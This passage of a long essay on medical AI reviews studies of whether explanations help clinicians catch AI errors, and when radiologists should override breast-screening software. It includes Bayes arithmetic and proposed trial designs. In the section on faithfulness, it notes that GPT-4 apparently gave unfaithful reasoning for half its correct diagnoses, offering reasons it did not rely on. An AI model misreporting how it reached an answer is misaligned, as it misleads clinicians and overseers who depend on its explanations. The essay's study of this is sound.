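| All outputs | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Explanations that look faulty are three times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones, so by Bayes' theorem, seeing one raises the odds of an error from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. Seeing an explanation that looks sound halves the odds to 1:8. A 43% chance of error justifies a further check but not reversing the output.

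If explanations looked faulty for 20% of wrong outputs, the same rate as for correct ones, the chance of an error would stay at 20% whether or not the explanation looked faulty. If they looked faulty for only 10% of wrong outputs, so that the tool was more convincing when it was wrong, an output with a sound-looking explanation would have a 22% chance of being wrong.

To find out whether an explanation helps clinicians, researchers have to count how often clinicians accept wrong outputs with and without it. They also have to count how often clinicians accept right outputs, because an explanation that made clinicians suspicious of everything would lead them to accept fewer of both.

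Overall accuracy can't replace separate counts of how often clinicians accept right and wrong outputs, because it can rise while they catch fewer errors. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Without explanations, clinicians accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so they make 640 + 120 = 760 correct decisions. Explanations make them more trusting, and they now accept 95% of the right ones and 55% of the wrong ones, for 760 + 90 = 850 correct decisions. Accuracy has risen by nine percentage points, but clinicians catch 90 errors instead of 120. Their trust in the tool has also risen, and their confidence probably has too.

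### Radiologists and GPT-4's reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group of 24 radiologists worked without advice. The others received advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4, a large language model that generates text and can also process images. Of these, 24 saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, and 23 saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought).

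Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group, which had no advice (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the answer alone (0.3 to 14.2). Neither the answer alone nor the list significantly improved accuracy over no advice. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that, in this controlled setting, explaining the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors in LLM predictions".

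They also report how often radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis, depending on whether the diagnosis and its explanation were right. For the list, the figures refer to the top-ranked diagnosis.

| Advice | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 30.6% | 25.0% | 90.1% | 81.2% |
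| Ranked list | 80.0% | 63.3% | 87.7% | 75.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% | no cases | 90.8% | 94.0% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice far less often with step-by-step reasoning than with a list of five options, and the conclusion about error detection relies mainly on this contrast. But the natural comparison is with an answer without an explanation, and against that the reasoning made no difference (30.4% against 30.6%). The list may have been a bad format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

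The 7.2-point advantage over the bare answer must therefore have another source, and the percentages and group sizes are enough to work it out. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it was right in 16 of the 20 cases, and radiologists followed 340 of the 368 right diagnoses it gave them. With the bare answer, it was right in 15 cases, and radiologists followed 320 of 360. Radiologists were therefore correct by following correct advice in 73.9% of all diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 66.7% with the bare answer. That difference accounts for the whole 7.2-point advantage, so correct diagnoses that radiologists reached against wrong advice added nothing to it. About 4.4 of the points arose because GPT-4 was right more often, and about 2.8 because radiologists followed right advice more often.

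The same arithmetic shows that GPT-4's reasoning was wrong for all four of its wrong diagnoses and for eight of its 16 right ones. A radiologist who could recognise wrong reasoning could have raised her estimate of the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 20% to 33% when she saw it, and lowered it to zero when the reasoning was sound. Yet radiologists followed right diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was wrong as when it was right. They followed them slightly more often when it was wrong, but that may well be chance. Perhaps they couldn't tell the difference, since reasoning that is plainly wrong to someone who knows the answer may look fine to someone who doesn't.

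Radiologists who saw an explanation with the AI's diagnosis followed about 92% of correct diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones. Those who saw only the diagnosis were almost as good at telling them apart, presumably because radiologists in both groups looked at the images and formed their own opinions.

Spitzer and colleagues ran two checks to account for differences in GPT-4's accuracy between formats. The first included only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in these cases. Clinicians' accuracy was 94.0% with it, 95.8% with the list and apparently 89.6% with the bare answer. The researchers note that this check excludes the cases where the advice mattered most. The second check was a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The step-by-step group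 was still more accurate than the bare-answer group (p = 0.016). The format itself may therefore matter, but the regression's outcome was overall accuracy, which doesn't separate accepting good advice from rejecting bad advice.

The experiment was too small to show that reasoning doesn't help with errors. Radiologists made 92 decisions about wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step group and 120 in the bare-answer group. Even if we treat these decisions as independent, the data are consistent with the step-by-step group following wrong diagnoses anywhere from about ten percentage points less often to about 14 points more often. But the figures don't support the claim that radiologists did better because they caught more of GPT-4's mistakes.

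### Skin cancer, brain tumours and broken bones

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) is more informative about wrong outputs. In this study, clinicians diagnosed images as melanoma or harmless moles, first without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlined where in the image the software had found them.

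| | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with all outputs | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with wrong outputs | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 66.2% without AI. The AI's diagnosis alone improved it a good deal, and adding explanations brought no significant further gain (p = 0.34). But the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by 18%.

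Clinicians' agreement with wrong outputs rose by 4.8 points with explanations, when it should have fallen if the explanations had exposed errors. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the rise could be chance, but there is little room for a useful fall. Agreement with wrong outputs also rose by more than agreement overall. On these averages, explanations made clinicians more likely to agree with the AI but no more selective about which outputs they accepted.

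Clinicians' trust didn't follow the AI's uncertainty. In the study's last phase, they could see how certain the software was, but their average trust score was 6.95 when its certainty was high and 6.96 when it was low. When clinicians agreed with a diagnosis, they trusted it slightly more if the features in the software's explanation resembled the ones they had chosen. That reaction is understandable, but the resemblance doesn't show that the diagnosis is right, because the clinician and the software can both pick out the same misleading feature.

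A successor study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis and then with explanations as well, while software or a dedicated device recorded their eye movements. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.013) but amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 25 who used the dedicated device, accuracy rose by a similar amount, but the change was not significant.

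The dermatologists saw the explanations only on images they had already diagnosed, so some of the gain may be due to a second look. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a second look can help a doctor who doesn't remember the first. Randomizing the order of the two conditions would have dealt with the problem.

The study doesn't report how often dermatologists accepted wrong outputs. In the 753 pairs of diagnoses used to analyse eye movements, agreement with the AI rose from 644 to 658 when explanations were present. The AI was right in most cases, so slightly more agreement would raise accuracy even if dermatologists caught no more of its errors. Dermatologists looked longer at images when they disagreed with the AI, with or without explanations. When the AI was wrong, their number of fixations (pauses of the eye) didn't differ significantly between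 the two conditions.

Neurosurgeons gained little from heat maps in a 2024 experiment by Jin and colleagues, which Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. When the heat map led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the new decision was wrong 31% of the time. Most changes were therefore improvements, but there were too few to raise accuracy much.

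The AI was wrong much more often in an experiment with radiographers, who take X-rays. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a program that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a real hospital. The participants, 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, looked at X-rays of arms and hands, then at heat maps of the same images, and then at the program's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. Their trust in the program fell during the study, so they had probably noticed that it was unreliable, but general distrust isn't enough to identify which of the 21 outputs to reject.

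### Experiments that planted errors

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI that reads medical images. The studies involved 861 clinicians, with a median of ten per study. The reviewers counted how many studies measured each outcome directly and how many found that explanations improved it.

| Outcome | Studies measuring it directly | Share with a positive result |
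|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 91% |
| Clinicians' understanding | 33 | 76% |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 33% |

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that they helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although some of its outputs were deliberately wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with explanations that ranged from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location, and their accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. In the mixed study, explanations made clinicians more confident both when the output was right and when it was wrong.

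In the experiment closest to breast screening, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical descriptions of the finding reduced their reliance on incorrect AI suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their review's main count because its designers had made the explanations by hand. That is a real limitation, since an actual program's mistakes might come with stranger heat maps than a designer would draw. In another study in the review, which tracked physicians' eye movements, the physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

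He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, planted errors in the explanations instead of the outputs. Their software recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a second program lists the facts that most influenced each dose, such as recent blood sugar readings. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases. Their doses differed from those agreed on by three specialists by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation too. Adding the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over the recommended dose alone, but the clinicians' confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 without AI to 7.8 with the dose and 8.5 with both.

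In ten further cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations without warning the clinicians, so that the listed facts had the wrong effects. Specialists checked that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense. The benefit of the explanations, measured by an index that combined accuracy and confidence, shrank or turned into harm, most of all for the junior clinicians.

He and colleagues take this as evidence that bad explanations are dangerous, which seems right. But the experiment can't show whether clinicians use explanations to detect errors, because the faults were random and no more likely to accompany a wrong dose than a right one. It is also unclear whether the junior clinicians believed the nonsense and adjusted the dose accordingly, or noticed it and rejected a dose that happened to be good. Advocates of explanations would hope for the second reaction, but an index that mixes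 accuracy with confidence can't distinguish it from the first.

### Whether an explanation reflects what the program did

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what led the program to its output. Suppose a program calls a mole a melanoma because the photograph includes a ruler, which doctors often place beside suspicious moles. A faithful explanation would mention the ruler and so reveal the mistake, whereas one that described the mole's irregular edge would hide it.

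Researchers can test whether a heat map is faithful by altering the parts of the image it marks as important. If the map is faithful, the program's output should change. Chanda and colleagues (2024) scrambled the marked pixels and measured the change in the program's score. A large change shows that the program relied on those parts, but not which features in them mattered.

A program whose heat maps look much more sensible may be barely more accurate. In the same study, Chanda and colleagues compared their system with a standard image classifier trained without dermatologists' annotations. Their system focused on the mole about nine times as strongly, relative to the surrounding skin, but its balanced accuracy was 81%, against 80% for the standard classifier.

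Even a perfectly faithful heat map would miss a common kind of error. If a program mistakes a harmless cyst for a tumour, it will mark the cyst, and the mark will look much like one on a real tumour. By the test above, the explanation looks sound whether the output is right or wrong, so seeing it does not change the chance of an error. All-clears are even harder to check, because nothing would make the program mark a tumour it has failed to detect.

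Written reasoning can at least describe what the program supposedly saw, but a language model may give reasons it didn't rely on. Spitzer and colleagues mention this problem in passing, citing research in which explanations turned out to be unfaithful and therefore "of little help to verify a model's reasoning process". Their own data may show the same problem. GPT-4 gave wrong reasoning for eight of its right diagnoses, which was half of them. Unless the mistakes were incidental or it was lucky each time, something other than the stated reasoning must have led it to those answers.

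Developers can make wrong outputs harder to catch by improving how explanations look. He et al. had specialists repeatedly review their explanations, then added constraints that pushed the explanations towards medical common sense. One patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 to 3 units, and his blood sugar after lunch then rose. The original explanation counted this as a reason for a lower dose, which is medically backwards, but after the researchers added a constraint, it counted as a reason for a higher dose. The share of listed items that specialists judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

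But the constraints applied to the program that writes the explanations, not to the one that calculates the doses. If the dosing program had lowered the dose for a backwards reason, the original explanation was accurate, and a clinician would have wanted to see it. The original could also have been wrong, since these explanations are only estimates. Constraining explanations to be sensible makes them look faulty less often, which is useful when the output is right but removes the warning when it is wrong.

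### Explanations that clinicians can check

The best defense of explanations is that most of these experiments tested the wrong kind. A heat map contains no claim that a clinician could find to be false. A checkable claim, such as "there is a new cluster of calcium specks in the left breast", can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the program reached its output, because the radiologist can look for the specks and compare the image with an earlier one. If the specks aren't there, she has a reason to doubt the flag.

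Explanations of this kind should work best when the mistake is in the data, as it was when NarxCare flagged Kathryn because of her pets' prescriptions. A list of the prescriptions behind the flag would have given her physicians something specific to ask her about.

Ud Din and colleagues also think the type of explanation matters. They found the most encouraging results for explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases, and on medical concepts, such as anatomical landmarks. The two studies with a positive safety result, both by Cabitza and colleagues, used approaches of this kind. In one, clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. In the other, they saw similar past cases instead of an overlay on the image, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both designs require clinicians to compare possibilities rather than simply accept a highlighted area.

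This evidence is still thin. The two studies came from one research group and had 10 and 16 participants. In the trial that the reviewers describe as the most rigorous, altered images showing what would have changed the AI's output did better than heat maps. But its 118 participants weren't medical experts, and it measured outcomes such as trust and satisfaction. A study of ultrasound scans in six hospitals was larger than most, with 46 clinicians, but it mainly found that they considered concept-based explanations useful in about three quarters of cases. Usefulness ratings were also high for heat maps.

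The 2024 melanoma study is also a problem for this reply, because its explanations were designed to be checkable. The software looked for each feature separately, then diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features, so the listed features were the basis of the diagnosis. A dermatologist could look at each outlined area and decide whether the feature was there, but agreement with wrong outputs still didn't fall.

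One reason may be that dermatologists don't agree about which features support a diagnosis. When two clinicians explained their diagnoses of the same image, the overlap between the features they chose averaged only 0.28 on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). The overlap between clinicians and the software was 0.27. If two experts usually pick different features, an unexpected feature on the software's list is weak evidence that the software is wrong.

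An explanation can expose an error only if the clinician can reliably check it. Clinicians can check a prescription, a laboratory value, the date of an operation or a lump that a second image can confirm, but they may not be able to check "grey patterns". For mammography, this suggests that comparisons with earlier images are more promising than marks on the current one, although they wouldn't help the 64-year-old woman at her first screening, who has no earlier images.

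### A trial that would settle the question

A hospital cannot use these studies to decide whether to buy software with explanations in order to catch errors. Ud Din and colleagues call for large, preregistered trials that include wrong outputs and measure error detection. The problems described above suggest further requirements.

A trial of explanations should give every group of clinicians the same outputs, so that better advice isn't mistaken for better judgement, as partly happened in the GPT-4 experiment. One group would see the output alone, another would also see a heat map, and a third would also see an explanation with claims to check. A fourth would see the output and be asked to look at the case again, because an explanation may help only by slowing people down. The trial should assign clinicians to these groups at random rather than give everyone explanations last.

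The trial should use the program's own mistakes, with the explanations it gave for them. Planted errors can show whether clinicians accept wrong outputs too readily, but the trial also needs to show what explanations look like when a real program fails. Clinicians should record whether each explanation looks faulty before they learn whether the output was correct. The researchers could then fill in the first table in this section with real numbers and see whether any failure lay in the explanations or in how clinicians used them.

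The study would mainly measure how often clinicians accept wrong outputs and how often they accept right ones, separately for flags and all-clears. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the acceptance of wrong outputs, each group would have to make about 290 decisions about wrong outputs. Spitzer and colleagues had 92 in their step-by-step group. If each radiologist read 20 cases, four of them with wrong outputs, a group would need about 73 radiologists to reach 290 decisions, and somewhat more to allow for the tendency of one person's decisions to be similar.

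Including more errors per radiologist would make the study cheaper, but people who see a tool fail often will stop trusting it, as Rainey and colleagues' participants did, and may then behave differently from radiologists who use a good one. This is hard to avoid in breast screening, where a wrong all-clear is rare. Researchers could add a few past mammograms with known errors to each radiologist's routine list over several months, so that no patient's care would depend on the answers.

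## Whether overriding the tool helps or harms patients

A radiologist overrides the software by dismissing a flag or by recalling a woman with a low score. Her patients benefit only if she does this mostly when the software is wrong. Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas decades before software could read a mammogram, and their results don't favour the expert.

### The broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person, a clinician's judgement and a formula derived from past cases. He found about 20 studies that had tried both. In every one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians, although many of the formulas were far from the best possible.

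Some psychologists thought such comparisons missed the point. Gordon Allport had argued in the 1940s that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Meehl's studies don't solve this, which is the reference class problem again, because a formula can make fewer mistakes than a clinician over many people and still give each of them the wrong probability.

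Meehl also described a case in which the clinician should overrule the formula. The formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. A broken leg is easy to verify, nearly rules out the trip, and is so rare that the formula won't include it. Anna's steroids were a weaker case of the same kind, since they made an all-clear unreliable but not certainly wrong.

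Many facts seem to justify overriding a formula. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong overrides outnumber the right ones. They thought clinicians might do better if they overrode it less readily. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000), found that formulas were more accurate on average and that clinicians were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of studies.

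I don't think hospitals should apply these results directly to radiologists, because much of this research was about predicting behaviour. A radiologist is looking for something that is either in the breast or not, and she can order a test if she is unsure. The older research is a good reason to be suspicious of overrides in general, but we can't use it to judge how good hers are.

### How strong the contrary evidence has to be

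Whether she should override depends partly on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of acting if she has it, and *H* the harm of acting if she doesn't. Acting is better than not acting when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

which rearranges to

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If finding a cancer does 19 times as much good as a needless recall does harm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. This is the earlier formula, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* = *B*/*H*.

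A clinician should therefore dismiss a flag if the probability of disease, given everything she knows, is below the threshold, and act despite an all-clear if it is above. So she should not dismiss a flag just because it is probably a false alarm. Most flags in breast screening probably are, including many that radiologists should follow.

Suppose a flag has a predictive value of 9% and the threshold is 5%. The radiologist notices something reassuring, perhaps that the marked spot looks the same as it did several years ago. Suppose this finding appears in 20% of flagged women with cancer and 50% of those without, a ratio of 0.4. Of 1,000 flagged women, 90 have cancer and 910 don't, so the finding appears in 18 women with cancer and 455 without. Only 18 of these 473 women, or 3.8%, have cancer. This is below the threshold, so she should dismiss the flag.

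The gain from this policy is modest. Dismissing all 473 flags spares 455 women a needless recall but misses 18 cancers, which together count the same as 342 needless recalls. If radiologists often mistakenly thought they saw the reassuring finding, the policy could easily do more harm than good.

The more reliable the flag, the stronger the contrary evidence must be. The table gives the minimum strength, measured as the finding's frequency among flagged patients without the disease divided by its frequency among flagged patients with it.

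| Predictive value of the flag | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.9 times | none needed |
| 28% | 7.4 times | 3.5 times |
| 50% | 19 times | 9 times |

If the threshold for acting is 10%, a flag with a predictive value of 9% isn't enough reason to act in the first place. A broken leg would pass every test in the table, but a vague impression that the image looks harmless might not pass even the easiest one.

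Overriding an all-clear can require much stronger evidence. If one in 1,000 patients with an all-clear has the disease, a finding must be more than 50 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it to raise a patient's probability of disease above 5%.

### Counting the same finding twice

A finding counts against a flag only if the flag's predictive value doesn't already reflect it. The 9% in the example is close to the rate for alerts in PRAIM, where an alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. A radiologist's initial judgment that the images are unsuspicious therefore doesn't count against the alert, because a radiologist made the same judgment in every case the 9% is based on.

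If she treats her own first impression as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 0.4, she will get a 3.8% chance of cancer and dismiss the alert. But every alert follows an unsuspicious first reading, so the same reasoning would lead her to dismiss them all. In the example with 1,000 flags, she would spare 910 women a recall and miss all 90 cancers. If one missed cancer is as bad as 19 unnecessary recalls, the missed cancers are almost twice as bad as the recalls she avoids.

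A subtler mistake is to take the 0.4 from a study of all screened women. Suppose that in such a study a smooth edge on a lump is 0.4 times as common with cancer as without it, but the software already gives smooth-edged lumps lower scores. The ones it still flags probably look suspicious in some other way. Among flagged women, a smooth edge might therefore be 0.8 times as common with cancer as without it. The probability of cancer then falls only from 9% to 7.3%, and the radiologist should still recall the patient.

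A clinician will seldom have a figure measured among women the software flagged, but she can ask whether the software had access to the information she is relying on. A comparison with an earlier image, or a record showing that the scar the software marked comes from an old operation, is more likely to be new evidence than another look at the same image.

### How MASAI's radiologists handled flags

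Radiologists in the MASAI trial were instructed to recall women with the highest 1% of scores, except for obvious false positives, but they dismissed most of the flags in this category. Hernström and colleagues report that in the full trial the software put 655 examinations in the category, and radiologists recalled about 255 of the women (38.9%) but not the other 400.

The interim report by Lång and colleagues, on the first 40,000 women in the AI arm, also gives the cancers found at each score level. The middle row below comes from subtracting the top 1% from all women with a score of 10.

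| AI score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% | 490 | 189 (38.6%) | 136 | 72% |
| Other scores of 10 | 2,385 | 227 (9.5%) | 72 | 32% |
| 1 to 9 | 36,815 | 440 (1.2%) | 36 | 8% |

Either the radiologists thought that six in ten of the highest scores were obvious false positives, or they didn't follow the instruction strictly. Two radiologists read every examination with a score of 10, but the second could see the first one's assessment, so the readings weren't independent.

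MASAI therefore tested a workflow in which radiologists rejected most of the software's strongest warnings. It found more cancers, and the rejections kept false positives from rising much. If radiologists had recalled the other 400 women and none had cancer, false positives in the AI arm would have risen by about 50%, from 772 to about 1,170. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have more than tripled the recall rate. A hospital that automatically recalled flagged women couldn't cite MASAI as evidence that this was safe, even if it used the same software.

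Results from other programmes are consistent with this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found that recalls fell by about a fifth after a Danish programme introduced AI but rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The reviewers think the difference depends on where a programme sets its threshold and how it settles disagreements, not on the algorithm.

The radiologists also overrode low scores. Of the 440 women they recalled with scores of 1 to 9, 8% had cancer, so these recalls were justified on average if the threshold is 5%. About a quarter of the recalls were for symptoms the women had reported. In PRAIM, only about 1% of the women whom radiologists recalled despite a "normal" tag had cancer. With the same 5% threshold, those recalls did more harm than good overall, although they found 20 cancers. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is 100 times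 as bad as a needless recall would disagree.

### Following too often and overriding too often

Automation bias can lead a clinician to act on a false flag (an error of commission) or to miss something because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission).

Lång and colleagues conclude that the scores and marks in MASAI didn't seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate stayed the same. But that rate doesn't measure errors of omission. It is also weak evidence about errors of commission. Most examinations in the AI arm had one reader instead of two, which Lång and colleagues say produces fewer false positives. An increase due to automation bias could have cancelled out that reduction. They also warn that radiologists may come to rely on the software too much.

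Experiments with planted errors show the bias more directly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, and radiologists at every level of experience did much worse on those images, with the largest drop among the least experienced. No actual program was involved, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they attribute to AI, whatever its quality.

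The 2021 experiment by Rainey and colleagues used a real program, but a poor one. It was right only as often as if it had called all 21 examinations normal, since 12 of them showed no abnormality. Its feedback also did not improve students' accuracy when the patient had an abnormality. Clinicians should often override a tool this bad, so the results are a poor guide to what happens with a good one.

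Clinicians can also ignore good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists predictions from a chest X-ray model of the late 2010s. The model was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also made the double-counting error described above, treating the predictions and their own opinion as separate evidence although both came from the same image.

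This is consistent with the mammography experiment, because the same radiologist may follow wrong advice about an image that puzzles her and reject correct advice about one she thinks is easy.

The melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues (2024) suggests that overriding can make clinicians less accurate than the software. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis reached a balanced accuracy of 72.3%, while the software alone reached 81%. If the software did equally well on the images the clinicians saw, they would have gained almost nine points by accepting all its diagnoses. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the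 person was the better of the two and hurt when the AI was. Most of these experiments weren't about medicine, and nearly all the systems were older than today's language models.

### When rejecting wrong advice is not enough

In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026), radiologists diagnosed quiz cases with a 2024 version of GPT-4 and were fairly good at choosing which of its diagnoses to reject. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning rejected 64 of its 92 wrong diagnoses and 28 of its 368 right ones, so about seven in ten of their rejections were correct.

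But a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. Sánchez distinguishes perceptual tasks, in which software flags something in an image, from open-ended reasoning, in which the clinician has to work out what could be wrong with the patient. A radiologist can correct a false cancer flag by dismissing it, but if GPT-4 suggests the wrong disease, there may be dozens of others to choose from. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning rejected 28 correct diagnoses and 64 wrong ones. To do better than GPT-4 alone, they needed to replace more than 28 of the 64 wrong diagnoses (44%) with correct ones.

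Even with yes-or-no outputs, the same pattern of overriding can help patients with one tool and harm them with another. A doctor might, for example, reverse 70% of wrong outputs and 8% of right ones, roughly as these radiologists did.

| Accuracy of the tool | Errors corrected per 1,000 outputs | Errors introduced | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 140 | 64 | 76 fewer errors |
| 90% | 70 | 72 | 2 more errors |
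| 95% | 35 | 76 | 41 more errors |

Her skill at spotting mistakes is the same in every row, but a better tool makes fewer mistakes for her to spot. This is a reason for caution about all of these experiments, because the programs they tested are now at least two years old. If a hospital switches to more accurate software, its clinicians may need to override it less often than they learnt to, and people may not notice if they don't.

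### The women whose flags nobody followed up

Researchers running an experiment know the right answer for every case, but doctors in practice usually learn it only for the patients they act on. All 189 women whom MASAI's radiologists recalled from the top 1% in the interim analysis had further tests. The 301 women they didn't recall had none as part of screening, so nobody knew whether the radiologists were right to dismiss them. For the same reason, nobody knows whether PRAIM's radiologists were right to reject 1,156 alerts.

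We can still rule out the worst possibility in MASAI, that the radiologists chose at random which women to recall. If they had, cancer would have been as common among the women they dismissed as among those they recalled, around 72%. In the full trial, that would make nearly 290 cancers among the 400 dismissed women. But Gommers and colleagues report that only 82 women in the entire AI arm had an interval cancer. Some missed cancers would grow too slowly to appear within two years, but it is hard to believe that over 200 did. The radiologists could evidently tell many of the false alarms from the cancers.

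It is much harder to say whether they dismissed too many. With a threshold of 5%, their dismissals were right on average if fewer than 20 of the 400 women had cancer. In the retrospective study of this version of the software, 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. If the share was the same in MASAI, about 37 of its 82 interval cancers did. If all 37 were among the 400 women, the rate was about 9% and the radiologists dismissed too many flags. If only four were, the rate was 1% and the dismissals were right on average. The number of cancers found at screening would be the same in both cases.

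Tracing interval cancers back to their scores would partly narrow this range. A cancer diagnosed 20 months after screening may not have existed when the radiologist dismissed the flag, while one that was visible at the time may not be found until the next round. Radiologists can look at the old images again, as Subelack and colleagues had them do, but a radiologist reviewing only women with cancer already knows the outcome in every case.

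The choice of cases can also exclude the patients who would show whether overriding the tool does harm. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* is a retrospective study of women screened at a Norwegian hospital whose scores were in the top 5% but whose mammograms both radiologists had passed. It included only women who stayed free of cancer through two more screening rounds. This is a sensible way to study false alarms, but it can't show how often such dismissals are wrong, because the sample included only correct ones.

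Missing outcomes also make it hard for radiologists to improve. Hernström and colleagues think MASAI's radiologists may have come to trust the software more because they saw the results of tests on recalled women. A radiologist soon finds out whether a flag she followed was cancer or a false alarm, but she may never hear about a cancer behind a flag she dismissed.

### How to test overriding itself

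MASAI randomised women to be screened with or without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of overriding it. A trial of overriding would have to randomise what happens after the radiologist and the software disagree. It could work like this:

1. The radiologist records her own reading before she sees the output, then her decision afterwards and her reason for any override.
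2. If she wants to dismiss a flag, a computer randomly decides whether her dismissal stands or the woman has further imaging anyway.
3. Researchers follow everyone through a cancer registry until at least the end of the next screening round.
4. They compare cancers, false alarms and the stage of the cancers between the two groups.

The women who have further imaging show how often cancer was present when a flag was dismissed. The others show what happens when the dismissal stands, including how many of those cancers appear later and how advanced they are by then. The recorded reasons would show which kinds of exception are justified. For example, "unchanged since the last image" might prove a good reason to dismiss a flag and "looks benign to me" a bad one.

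The first of these measurements is feasible. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the true rate of cancer among dismissed flags is 2%. Researchers would need to test roughly 350 women to have about an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below the threshold, so radiologists would have to dismiss about 700 flags. If they dismissed flags at the same rate as they dismissed the top 1% of scores in MASAI, this would take about 93,000 women screened with AI, less than twice the number in MASAI's AI arm. Finding out whether overriding affects deaths from breast cancer would take a far larger trial.

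Some women would have extra imaging that their radiologist thought unnecessary, so they would have to consent beforehand. The imaging would also have to be better at finding cancers than another mammogram, or it could miss the same ones.

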